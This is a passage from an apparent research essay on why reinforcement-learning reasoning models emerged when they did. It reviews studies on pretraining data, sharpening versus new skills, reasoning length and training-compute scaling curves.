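The American company Essential AI tested a related skill during pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), it planted errors in chains of thought and recorded whether a model could still reach the right answer. The ability to recover appeared early and improved steadily. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, could recover from errors on all six kinds of task after pretraining on 4 trillion tokens.

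Base models seldom use this ability unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500. At that rate, about three of the 512 answers in a training step like R1-Zero's would include reflection. That is enough for reinforcement learning to make reflection more common, provided those answers are correct more often than the others.

DeepSeek had drawn attention to an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, when the model appeared to stop and rethink its approach. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already did this before that training. Asked about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Nearly all the other base models they tested also showed some reflection.

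### Does the reflection improve answers?

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. Reflection may still help. If a model reflects mostly on hard problems, its reflective answers could be wrong more often even if reflection improved each one. Settling the question would require comparing answers to the same problem with and without reflection.

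*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" in 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that almost never used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. In one of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero at 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, while "wait" appeared four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from a prompt that suited the base model badly, but the trained model's final accuracy clearly didn't depend on using the word.

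A model may still check its work without announcing it, and counting words misses this kind of checking. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in Countdown. Early in training, Qwen would remark, for example, that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it tried one combination after another, without such remarks, until it found the solution.

Kou and colleagues found that when a language model is used to count habits, the counts can show a rise in self-correction where human readers see a fall, or the reverse. Gandhi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both relied on language models for their counts, so their charts of rising and falling habits are less certain than their accuracy figures. The fine-tuning experiment on Countdown is less affected by this problem, because its main result is a difference in accuracy between models trained on different examples.

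The evidence that reflection helps is good for Countdown, where examples of backtracking raised the score from 30% to 60%, but weak for competition mathematics.

Developers now add reflection before reinforcement learning begins. Kou and colleagues tracked OLMo-3 through training. During pretraining, it wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training on data that included reasoning examples, it did so about 4 times per 1,000 tokens, and its MATH-500 score had risen from 0.1% to 35.7%. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its use of the word. Success with such a base model is weak evidence that the method would have worked in 2022, because the developers had already trained the model on the kind of text that earlier reasoning models produced.

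### A test on an older model

The oldest model trained with reinforcement learning in these experiments is Mistral 7B, from 2023. A more decisive test of the base-model explanation would apply a modern recipe to a model from 2020–2022. Meta's OPT, from 2022, would be a good candidate because it is available to researchers in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. Experimenters could train it for thousands of steps, starting with easy problems and using a fixed rule for the reward, then do the same with a 2024 model of similar size.

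If OPT improved about as much as the newer model, the base-model explanation would be much less plausible. If OPT stalled early while the newer model kept improving, that would be the most direct support yet for the explanation. OPT can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the experimenters would have to lengthen its context window first or hold both models to short answers. Otherwise, they could mistake a shortage of tokens for reasoning for a weakness in the base model.

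*Mind the Gap* provides some evidence that OPT would stall early, but it measured how well models judge their own answers and did not train them with a verifier. Llama also looked unpromising at Countdown until it was trained on 1,000 examples, so a fair test should include a version of OPT trained on similar examples.

Until someone runs such a test, comparisons between model families are a risky substitute. Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 models on about 9 trillion, according to Rahman and colleagues, and the mixture of text also differed. In other comparisons, the models differ in size and release date as well. Results from Qwen are also hard to interpret because some of its models improve even when the rewards are random.

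The experiments that retrained Llama are more convincing because they changed one model's training text and left its size and design alone. They support the base-model explanation, but suggest that a model's suitability depended on its training text and had little to do with its release date. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B came out in the same month, and only Qwen was ready for this kind of training. A developer that had chosen its training text differently could have had a suitable model earlier.

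## Models trained from scratch, and whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers who pretrain a model themselves control all of its training data, instead of only the part they add when retraining Llama. They can also stop pretraining at any point and apply reinforcement learning to see how much pretraining data a model needs before reinforcement learning helps.

### Reinforcement learning after four billion tokens

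Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. About 20% of the text was mathematics, and most of the rest came from selected web pages. They trained each copy in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The problems came from a public collection modelled on GSM8K and MATH, and answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long.

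After pretraining on only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, five times as many, to use computing power efficiently. Pretraining on the 4 billion tokens took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3.

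The 18% is a best case, because whether these early runs worked depended on luck. Bansal and colleagues explained in a February 2026 blog post that they had run four random seeds and reported the best one. In the example they published, a successful run and a failed one had almost identical rewards during training and differed only in their performance on problems outside the training set. A group that could afford only one run might easily have concluded that the method didn't work on its model.

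The failures stopped once the model had been trained on about 10 billion tokens. From then on, reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, and did about as well on pass@1 as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone used none of the worked solutions in the fine-tuning set.

These results show that a small, briefly trained model can learn from rewards, but not that it could have become anything like o1. Solving 18% of school-level word problems is far from solving the AIME, and the 2,048-token limit left little room for long reasoning.

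### More mathematics helped more than a larger model

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning added 5–10 points but never matched fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which required pretraining a new model from scratch. They trained one model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The other model still had 1 billion parameters, but they trained it on about 10 billion additional tokens, mostly mathematics.

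The larger model scored higher than the small one both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from the training. With the extra mathematics text, the gain was much larger, and reinforcement learning alone matched fine-tuning. Pretraining the larger model took four times the original computing power, while the extra text added only about 20%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger model. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 80 billion tokens, so it was undertrained, while the small model was trained on more than twice its recommended amount. The added text was also close to the test, since some of it was solutions to MATH-style problems. A larger model trained on proportionally more text might have gained more. Even so, a model this small improves with reinforcement learning, and it improves more when the base model has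 been trained on more mathematics. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not have to wait for very large models, and that the base model's training text matters more than its size.

Developers in 2021 could have afforded the computing power, but they probably couldn't have obtained the text. Part of the web data came from a collection published in 2024, whose creators had selected pages for quality. Part of the added mathematics reproduced the kind of rewritten web text that Wang and colleagues had used to improve Llama. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a corpus from 2021 would have been enough.

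### Choosing among formats the model has read

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning depends on its pretraining data. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with up to three sets of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM were short computer programs written by GPT-3.5, those in OpenMathInstruct1 were programs in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were in ordinary language. Because the formats differed, the researchers could tell which set a model was imitating when it answered a new question.

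They then trained the models on GSM8K problems, usually with PPO. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets mixed the formats at first, but within one pass through the problems, almost all its answers were TinyGSM-style programs. Its accuracy rose fastest during this switch. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture, converged on ordinary language instead.

Reinforcement learning usually favored the format in which the model had been most accurate at the start, but not always. In one case, the model wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format before reinforcement learning, then moved to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix but moved to OpenMathInstruct1, and its accuracy fell. So reinforcement learning can amplify a less accurate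 format if the pretraining data contains enough of it.

It also improved answers within a single format. Models that had read TinyGSM up to eight times gained more from reinforcement learning than those that had read it once. And practice on GSM8K helped the larger models with MATH-500, which they had not practised on:

| Solved problems in pretraining (1-billion-parameter models) | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Errors removed |
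|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 5% |
| TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 15% |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 made by far the largest difference to both the starting score and the gain. Its 14 million solutions to problems based on GSM8K and MATH were generated by Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, so a developer could not have had this text even a year before o1. People could have written similar solutions earlier, but not 14 million of them at a reasonable cost. This favours the version of the base-model explanation in which good models made better training text for the next ones, though OpenMathInstruct2 also differs from the other sets in size and format.

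### How much prior exposure is enough?

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) uses even stricter control, because a program generated every problem the models ever saw. The problems resemble school arithmetic. For example, if a zoo has 12 lions and 5 more elephants than lions, finding the total number of animals takes two operations. The program could add operations to make a problem harder, or change the setting from a zoo to a school without changing the arithmetic. An answer counted as correct only if every required step and the final number were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

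To study the effect of exposure, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Most of the text consisted of problems with 2 to 20 operations in one context. A small share, which they varied, consisted only of two-operation problems in a second context. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on both contexts equally, at every level of difficulty.

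When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the models failed to transfer their skill to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning took place in that context. At 1%, they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although they had never seen a long solution in that context during pretraining. A little exposure to the simplest cases was enough for reinforcement learning to build on, presumably because it let the models produce enough correct answers to reward.

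One per cent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens. This figure doesn't transfer to real corpora, because competition mathematics requires many more basic skills than these puzzles, and a larger model may learn from rarer examples. But the experiment makes a sudden change in results plausible. A developer who raised the share of mathematics from 0.1% to 1% might have seen reinforcement learning go from useless to effective.

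Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, dividing a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On problems just beyond the pretraining range, pass@1 was highest when reinforcement learning got only a fifth of the computing power. On the hardest problems, a larger share worked better, but a mixture still beat reinforcement learning alone. So part of the apparent progress in reinforcement learning could have come from the mid-training that developers added before it.

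### The case that training only sharpens

In all of these experiments, reinforcement learning depended on something the model had learned before. A stronger claim is that it only sharpens the model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. If this is true, nobody could have built o1, with any budget or algorithm for reinforcement learning, until pretraining had produced a base model that could occasionally solve the problems o1 solves.

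The best-known evidence for this view is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning, letting them answer each problem up to 1,024 times. The trained models did better with one answer, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

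Training can make a model more dependable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues followed the change during one run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

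| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful improvement came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly moved. After that, accuracy rose much more on the training problems than on new ones, and pass@256 fell faster. With 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the whole training set about 29 times by the end. Repeating so few problems may therefore have caused some of the fall in pass@256.

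Pass@k at very large k can also make a base model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one and would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems from 2024. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of them, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. To account for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the questions that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, then read the responses that reached the correct answer on the hardest remaining questions. For five of six questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution.

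Programming problems give better evidence, because a program that passes many tests is unlikely to be a guess. In a range of 51 problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues' evidence for sharpening is therefore fairly strong for the models and problems they tested.

### Three replies

Bansal and colleagues argue that the earlier fine-tuning causes the sharpening. When they fine-tuned their model on worked solutions first, pass@1 kept rising during reinforcement learning while pass@32 fell slightly. When they skipped fine-tuning, both rose. They suggest that reinforcement learning refines what a model has already learned if it was fine-tuned on solutions to the training problems, and that otherwise the model has to find its own solutions.

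This can't be the whole answer, since Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still solved more problems at large k. Zhao and colleagues also had no separate fine-tuning stage, and their small model's pass@64 fell slightly after reinforcement learning. But they had put millions of solved problems into pretraining, and Qwen's unpublished training text may well contain similar material. If it does, the result depends on whether a model has already read many solutions to problems of the same kind, and the stage of training at which it read them makes little difference.

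Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, which isn't enough to rule out sharpening in a weak model. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 20%, its pass@32 rises from 28% to over 99%, which looks like a large expansion even though the model could already solve the problem. With 256 attempts, the model would have solved it at least once before training 92% of the time. They would need to repeat the comparison with several hundred attempts to show that their model had learned to solve new problems.

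Longer training may also let reinforcement learning do more than sharpen what the base model can already do. According to Zhang and colleagues, ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, succeeded on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do poorly. Yue and colleagues measured pass@256 in runs of at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. But pass@256 fell as their training continued, so more steps alone are unlikely to help, and the choice of problems probably matters too.

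The most direct reply is an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly which skills the model had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. Then they used GRPO to train it on pairs of functions, with the output of the first as the input of the second, and tested it on functions that had not appeared in any training pair.

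This training, which used only pairs of functions, raised the model's accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on chains of three stayed close to zero. It would have been 73% if chaining only required applying the functions in turn. The model lacked the ability to combine functions, and practice on pairs taught it some of that ability.

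Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to the same pairs, but this barely helped with longer chains, so the examples alone were not enough. Reinforcement learning substantially raised pass@k on problems the starting model almost never solved, even with many attempts. On easier problems, which the starting model could already solve, they saw mostly sharpening. They argue that benchmarks containing many such problems can hide real learning on the harder ones.

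Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model before reinforcement learning, and it still learned to solve new problems, so fine-tuning alone doesn't prevent this. The result may differ from Bansal and colleagues' because Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuning covered only the separate functions and left the model to discover how to combine them.

### When reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening

Zhang and colleagues saw both effects in one kind of model. They pretrained it on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning at every level raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described.

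But when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on ones with 15 to 20, where it had been close to zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The model didn't learn much from practising on problems with 17 to 20 operations because it earned too few rewards.

Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than sharpen existing abilities, at least on artificial tasks. For this to happen, it seems that the model must already have the basic skills, and the problems must be just beyond what it can reliably do. On problems similar to those in pretraining, reinforcement learning usually only sharpens. Real mathematics contains both kinds of problem, and they are hard to tell apart without knowing what was in the model's pretraining data.

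Whether a combination of old skills counts as a new ability is also a matter of degree. Enough random attempts would produce any solution, so whether a model could already reach an answer depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A model that needed a million attempts and now needs two has, for practical purposes, gained an ability, even if the change counts as sharpening under a strict definition.

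### What this means for the date

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened abilities the base model already had, pretraining would set only the earliest date at which it could have worked. A base model might have been able to reach good answers for years before anyone trained it to give them reliably. Cobbe and colleagues succeeded in 2021 by choosing the best of many answers, which suggests there was at least some room for sharpening then. Researchers could check this on competition problems by having a surviving model from 2022, such as OPT, answer each one hundreds of times and then reading the correct solutions. This would take far less compute than training the model.

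If reinforcement learning can also combine skills, an earlier base model might have needed only the basic skills, provided that its developers trained it for long enough on problems of suitable difficulty. That would make the compute and task explanations more plausible. The base model would still have had to learn the basic skills first. Yuan and colleagues had to teach theirs the separate functions, and more practice could not make up for missing exposure in Zhang and colleagues' models.

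It is still unclear whether R1-Zero solved so many more AIME problems than its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, because of sharpening or new combinations of skills. Comparing the two models at several hundred attempts per problem would help, preferably on proofs or programs, where guessing is difficult. If the base model could already solve nearly everything that R1-Zero can, its pretraining probably mattered most. If it still couldn't solve many of those problems, R1-Zero's long run of reinforcement learning would account for more of the improvement.

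## Experiments that vary the length of reasoning and the training compute

Either the length of its answers or the compute DeepSeek spent on it can explain R1-Zero's long training run. The two are hard to separate because longer answers take more compute, even if the number of answers stays the same.

### What a longer answer costs

The compute for a run is roughly the number of rollouts, times the tokens in each rollout, times the operations per token. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and updating the model on that token takes about six more. R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 300 billion operations. The table shows the resulting compute for R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts at two answer lengths, both chosen for illustration.

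| | 500 tokens per answer | 10,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the whole run | 2.7 billion | 53 billion |
| Operations | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Compared with pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Steps possible with 8 × 10²⁰ operations | 10,400 | 520 |

A group with enough compute for 10,400 steps with short answers therefore has enough for only 520 with long ones. Longer answers also don't provide more feedback. This is part of the reason the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

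The simple calculation understates the compute that long answers need. The model has to process each new token in relation to all the earlier ones, which adds work as the answer grows. Generation also uses the hardware inefficiently, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours at 3.75% of pretraining compute, almost eight times the 0.5% in the table. Slow generation probably accounts for much of the difference.

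### R1-Zero's growing answers

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training, and the model also reflected more. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, its use of ten words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so the added length may explain part of that rise.

The word "wait" followed a different pattern. R1-Zero hardly used it early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. The DeepSeek-AI Team took this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

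The doubled token limit may be a simpler explanation for why "wait" became common. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump in accuracy and length at step 8,200 to this change. An answer that starts again halfway through needs more tokens, so the higher limit may have let more of these answers finish and earn a reward. To test this, DeepSeek would have had to continue training a second copy of the model under the old limit and see whether "wait" became common there as well.

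Long training runs also helped more on harder problems. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Researchers who judged progress by easy problems would have seen the gains stop early and had little reason to continue training.

The Kimi k1.5 paper also stresses length, as DeepSeek did. It lists both longer contexts and an improved learning algorithm among the key ingredients of the training, so it can't show how much the length contributed.

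### Raising the limit in stages

Agentica, a group at Berkeley, deliberately raised the limit on reasoning length. *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* describes a 2025 model with 1.5 billion parameters that the group trained with GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems. The group started with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1.

| Token limit | Training steps | 2024 AIME at the start | 2024 AIME at the end |
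|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 to 1,040 | 22.9% | 33% |
| 16,000 | 1,040 to 1,520 | 33% | 38% |
| 24,000 | From 1,520 | 38% | 43% |

(Agentica's page gives 43% for the end of the second stage, which conflicts with the starting figure for the third. A later page from the same group, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, gives 38%.)

Half of the improvement, the first ten points, came before the group raised the 8,000-token limit. But the starting model scored 28.8% in the group's standard evaluation, about six points more than at the start of the first stage, presumably because the limit had cut off some answers that would have been right. So more than half of the ten-point gain may come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

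The later gains can't be credited to length alone, because each stage added more training, and after the first stage Agentica also doubled the number of answers per problem. In the third stage, the improvement came within 200 steps, quickly enough to suggest that the higher token limit helped. A comparison run that stayed at 8,000 tokens would have made the effect of length much clearer.

Training in stages saved money. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR in 3,800 GPU-hours, for about $4,500. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure with an equally small model, using at least 32,000 tokens and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. Some of the saving came from starting with a model that had already learned long reasoning from R1, which no group could do before 2025.

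Training also discourages a model from writing at length if answers cut off at the length limit count as wrong, even when the reasoning was going well. For DeepCoder, a model for programming tasks, the Berkeley group ignored cut-off answers when it updated the model. DeepCoder could then use 64,000 tokens, although the group had trained it with a limit of 32,000. A developer who penalised every unfinished answer might mistake the effect of the scoring for evidence that long reasoning doesn't help.

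### Why room to think might matter

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that the length limit affects what kind of improvement a model makes. They think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model when the limit is below about 8,000 tokens, the problems are narrow, and the reward is simply right or wrong, because the easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat what has already succeeded. As successful answers become more common, they are sampled and rewarded more often, and the model's answers become shorter and less varied.

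With more room to reason, the model can chain together skills it already has. It can attempt a solution, check it, and revise it if the check fails. If the model is better at checking than at solving, longer chains are more likely to end in a correct answer, so training reinforces them and the model then tries even longer ones. The base model can do each step, but it might almost never write such a chain from start to finish. Similarly, the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment knew the separate functions but had to learn to combine them.

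A simple calculation shows how checking and length depend on each other. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and can fit several independent attempts into one answer. It stops at the first attempt it judges correct, or gives its last one if it runs out of room. The table compares a model that can't tell correct attempts from wrong ones, one that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, and one that judges every attempt correctly.

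| Attempts that fit in the answer | No judgement | Imperfect judgement | Perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 43% | 59% |
| 16 | 20% | 53% | 97% |

Room for more than one attempt helps a model only if it can also judge its attempts, and both are needed for either to be useful. Song and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and the older OPT models almost never judged their own answers usefully. Longer answers might therefore have done little for such models in 2022 or 2023, even if someone had paid for them. In practice, a good second attempt uses what the model learned from the first, so the attempts are not independent.

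The evidence in the post supports some parts of this argument better than others. In earlier experiments by Setlur and Kumar, reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed to solve in many attempts. When they also rewarded intermediate progress, the model solved many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. These results support the claim that training often only sharpens what the starting model can already do, but the experiments changed the reward, not the length limit. The evidence for chaining comes from their other work, in which models that were better at checking than at solving learned to write longer chains. Some of those models kept improving when allowed to write more at test time than in training.

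The 8,000-token figure is also only a rough guide, because the number of tokens a model needs depends on the problem. Four attempts at a school word problem fit easily into 2,000 tokens, while a single attempt at an olympiad problem may not.

### Better answers without longer ones

Accuracy can also rise while answers get shorter. Setlur and Kumar describe this under tight limits, though they consider it a limited kind of progress. Later commercial models have also done this on hard problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, its own collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between two versions released in 2025.

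These comparisons show that models can reach the same accuracy with different numbers of tokens. They are weaker evidence about 2024, because the newer models had different base models and training, and their developers could build on findings from earlier reasoning models. A model might need long answers to find a good method and later learn to apply it in fewer tokens.

Other evidence suggests that length mattered a great deal at the start. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, an ordinary chat model, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. The reasoning model was only slightly more accurate when both wrote the same number of tokens, and most of its advantage came from writing about 30 times as many.

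Raising the limit on the older model would not necessarily have produced the same gain. Ord believes that reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use the extra tokens productively. GPT-4o, which lacked such training, had gained little from extra tokens in DeepSeek's test. If this comparison is representative, training mattered mainly because it made longer reasoning useful.

### How o1 improved with compute

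OpenAI's two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME test show the effects of more training and of more thinking per answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but a later version of the plots includes relative amounts of compute. Ord used those amounts to estimate the slopes, and added a third curve, measured on a different version of AIME, from the launch of o1's successor, o3.

| What increased | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase |
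|---|---|---|---|
| o1's reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | About 16 |
| o1's thinking per answer | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | About 16 |

A tenfold increase in thinking therefore raised accuracy about twice as much as a tenfold increase in training. At these rates, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's o1 and o3 fit the same pattern, since o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning and could match o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens.

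At the left end of the first plot, with a hundredth of the final training compute, o1 already solved about a third of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI could apparently have seen a clear improvement from a much smaller run, which makes it less likely that o1 had to wait for one last increase in training compute. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed what other training the model had received by then or how long its answers were, and either could explain part of the difference from GPT-4o.

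The curves also show steady progress over a very wide range, with no sudden threshold, as the compute explanation predicts. But they track OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether a model from 2022 would have followed the same curve, improved more slowly, or not improved at all.

Longer answers may partly explain why additional training compute improves accuracy so little. If answers grow in proportion to the number of steps, total tokens grow with the square of the steps, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. Accuracy would then rise half as fast against the logarithm of compute as against the logarithm of steps, even if each step remained just as useful.

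Epoch AI accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, but is wary of Ord's figure of 10,000 because it rests on slopes read from a handful of points. Such slopes can depend on details that OpenAI has not published. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. Epoch cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch also thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise at first, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total cost.

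### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how accuracy depends on compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on some 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its average accuracy on another 1,000 problems, with 16 answers to each. They found that the results of stable runs followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

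R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the accuracy at that point, and R₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the accuracy ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a smaller value means faster progress. B sets how steep the curve is, and a larger value concentrates more of the gain around C_mid.

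The next table shows the effect of B for an invented model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Accuracy if B = 1 | Accuracy if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 28.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% |

With the steeper curve, a group that stopped after 200 GPU-hours would see less than half a point of improvement and might abandon a method that could add 40 points. The compute explanation therefore doesn't require a sudden change in how the method works. Near the curve's midpoint, accuracy rises almost in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as it does in OpenAI's plots. Ord suspects those plots show the middle of a larger S-curve.

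The flat beginning is the least certain part of the curve, though. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours when they fitted it, because the early results made the fit unstable. Small runs like those of 2022 and 2023 would probably fall in that range. The evidence for the rest of the curve is much better. In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, whose problems were not used in training, also rose steadily.

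### What raises the ceiling

The formula separates changes that raise the performance a model can reach from changes that only help it reach the same performance sooner. Khatri and colleagues varied one part of the training at a time and compared the fitted curves.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the answer limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| Using a larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model with a sixth of the compute |
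| Using larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| Calculating the final layer more precisely | From 0.52 to 0.61 | |
| Replacing the formula for updating the model | Much higher | Faster |
| Generating new answers without pausing for updates | About the same | Much faster |
| Rescaling the rewards differently | About the same | Similar |

Numerical precision has a surprisingly large effect on training. Developers often use different software to generate answers and to update the model, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small discrepancies can disrupt training. This supports the weaker form of the algorithm explanation, that the delay was due to engineering.

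A second set of experiments makes some of the ceilings look less certain. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Undoing the precision fix or returning to the older update formula made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the older formula slowed training. Perhaps several of the changes prevent the same kind of instability, so any one of them can be removed as long as the others remain.

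The fitted ceiling is also an estimate of performance with more compute than anyone used. Three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so small differences between recipes mean little. The distinction is still useful because some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so a researcher with a small budget could easily have chosen the wrong method.

The result on model size is the hardest to explain by compute alone. The larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a stronger starting model can replace a lot of training. But the two models also differed in their pretraining, so size may not be the whole reason.

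### Longer answers pay off late

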